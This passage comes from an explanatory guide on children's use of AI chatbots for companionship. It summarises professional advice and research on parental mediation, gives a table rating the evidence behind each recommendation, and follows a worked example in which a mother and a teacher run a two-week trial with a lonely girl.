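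According to the researchers, explicit messages stand out in a chat log and late nights can be noticed without reading it, while a complaint about a friend looks like any other conversation. Parents mostly described restricting use (39%) or supervising it (37%), and only 3% described using the chatbot with their child. One parent knew her daughter was deleting her chats. These percentages don't describe families in general, because people usually post on parenting forums when something has gone wrong, and some of these children were very young.

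Doctors' organisations give somewhat different advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in *Counseling patients and families on using AI chatbots* (2026), considers it unrealistic to tell families to avoid all chatbots. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (2026) says that AI companions are not safe for children and that parents should strongly consider restricting or removing them. A parent can follow both by removing a companion app but keeping a general chatbot. The advice is less helpful when a child uses the same chatbot for homework and companionship.

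A ban can also backfire. *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media* describes the theory that teenagers who see a restriction as a threat to their freedom want the forbidden thing more. *Exploring parental mediation trajectories and their associations with mental health and autonomy* notes that teenagers tend to do better when parents acknowledge their views and explain their rules. Neither claim is specific to chatbots.

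Parents can start by trying the chatbot themselves, as Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* recommends. The AAP suggests asking "Can you show me how it works?" and "How does it make you feel?" Mount Sinai's *Children and AI Friends* suggests that doctors ask "Do you ever talk to AI? What do you talk about?" A parent who starts by saying "You're addicted" or searching the child's phone will probably learn less the next time they talk. But a parent who has reason to fear for the child's life should search it.

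Teachers can cover topics that are awkward to raise at home. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the central lesson is that fluent, tactful replies don't demonstrate understanding, feelings or expertise. Pupils should also ask whose interests a company serves when it calls a product a friend. A class could give a chatbot the same invented quarrel twice, once from each side, and see whether it agrees with both. Teachers shouldn't ask pupils to reveal their own chats, and they shouldn't promise to keep a secret if a pupil may be in danger.

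| Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Take two weeks off | A randomised trial with adults who used AI mostly for practical tasks |
| Watch for withdrawal, poor sleep and falling grades | Expert opinion |
| Ask open questions and explain rules | Expert opinion on chatbots; research on parenting in general |
| Remove companion apps | Expert opinion; no trial with minors |
| Use the chatbot together | Expert opinion; few parents on Reddit described doing it |
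| Teach how chatbots work | Expert opinion; users who understand them still become attached |

Families can't do all of this without help. ParentMap quotes an expert who says it isn't fair to make individual parents responsible for teaching everything, and teachers need training and materials too.

### From first concern to review

Suppose that in the fifth week after the concert, the girl's teacher notices that the girl eats lunch alone and tells her mother, who has seen a light under the girl's door after midnight. Both adults know that the girl uses a chatbot for homework, but not that she confides in it.

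The mother tries the chatbot that evening. The next day, in the car, she says, "You've been up late. Is it homework, or are you talking to someone?" The girl says she talks to the chatbot about her friends. Before mentioning any worry, her mother asks what it helps with, and learns that the girl uses it when she feels worst because no one else is awake. She also asks whether anyone is bullying the girl and whether the girl has thought of hurting herself. If the girl had said yes to the second question, her mother would have stayed with her and sought help that day, and the rest of the plan would have waited.

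They agree on a two-week trial. The girl will keep using the chatbot for homework, but stop the nightly talks about the quarrel and leave her phone charging in the kitchen from eleven. The mother explains that she is worried about her daughter's sleep, and promises not to read old chats unless she fears for the girl's safety. An older cousin agrees to take calls in the evening. The teacher invites the girl to help with the school play at lunchtime, without mentioning the chatbot in front of other pupils. The girl decides for herself whether to answer her friends.

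Each of them has something simple to track. In the week before the trial, the girl ate alone on all five school days, was awake after midnight on four nights and rated her loneliness at seven out of ten. In the second week of the trial, she eats alone twice, is awake after midnight once and rates her loneliness at six. She has also written to one of the two friends.

This is enough for a decision, although it can't prove that the chatbot was the cause, because the play, the cousin and the earlier bedtime all changed at once. The girl may talk to the chatbot about personal matters again, but not after eleven, and she will tell her cousin about anything that keeps her awake. They agree to check the same counts a month later. If by then she is eating alone again or sleeping badly, her mother will take her to a doctor or the school counsellor, even if she has hardly used the chatbot.
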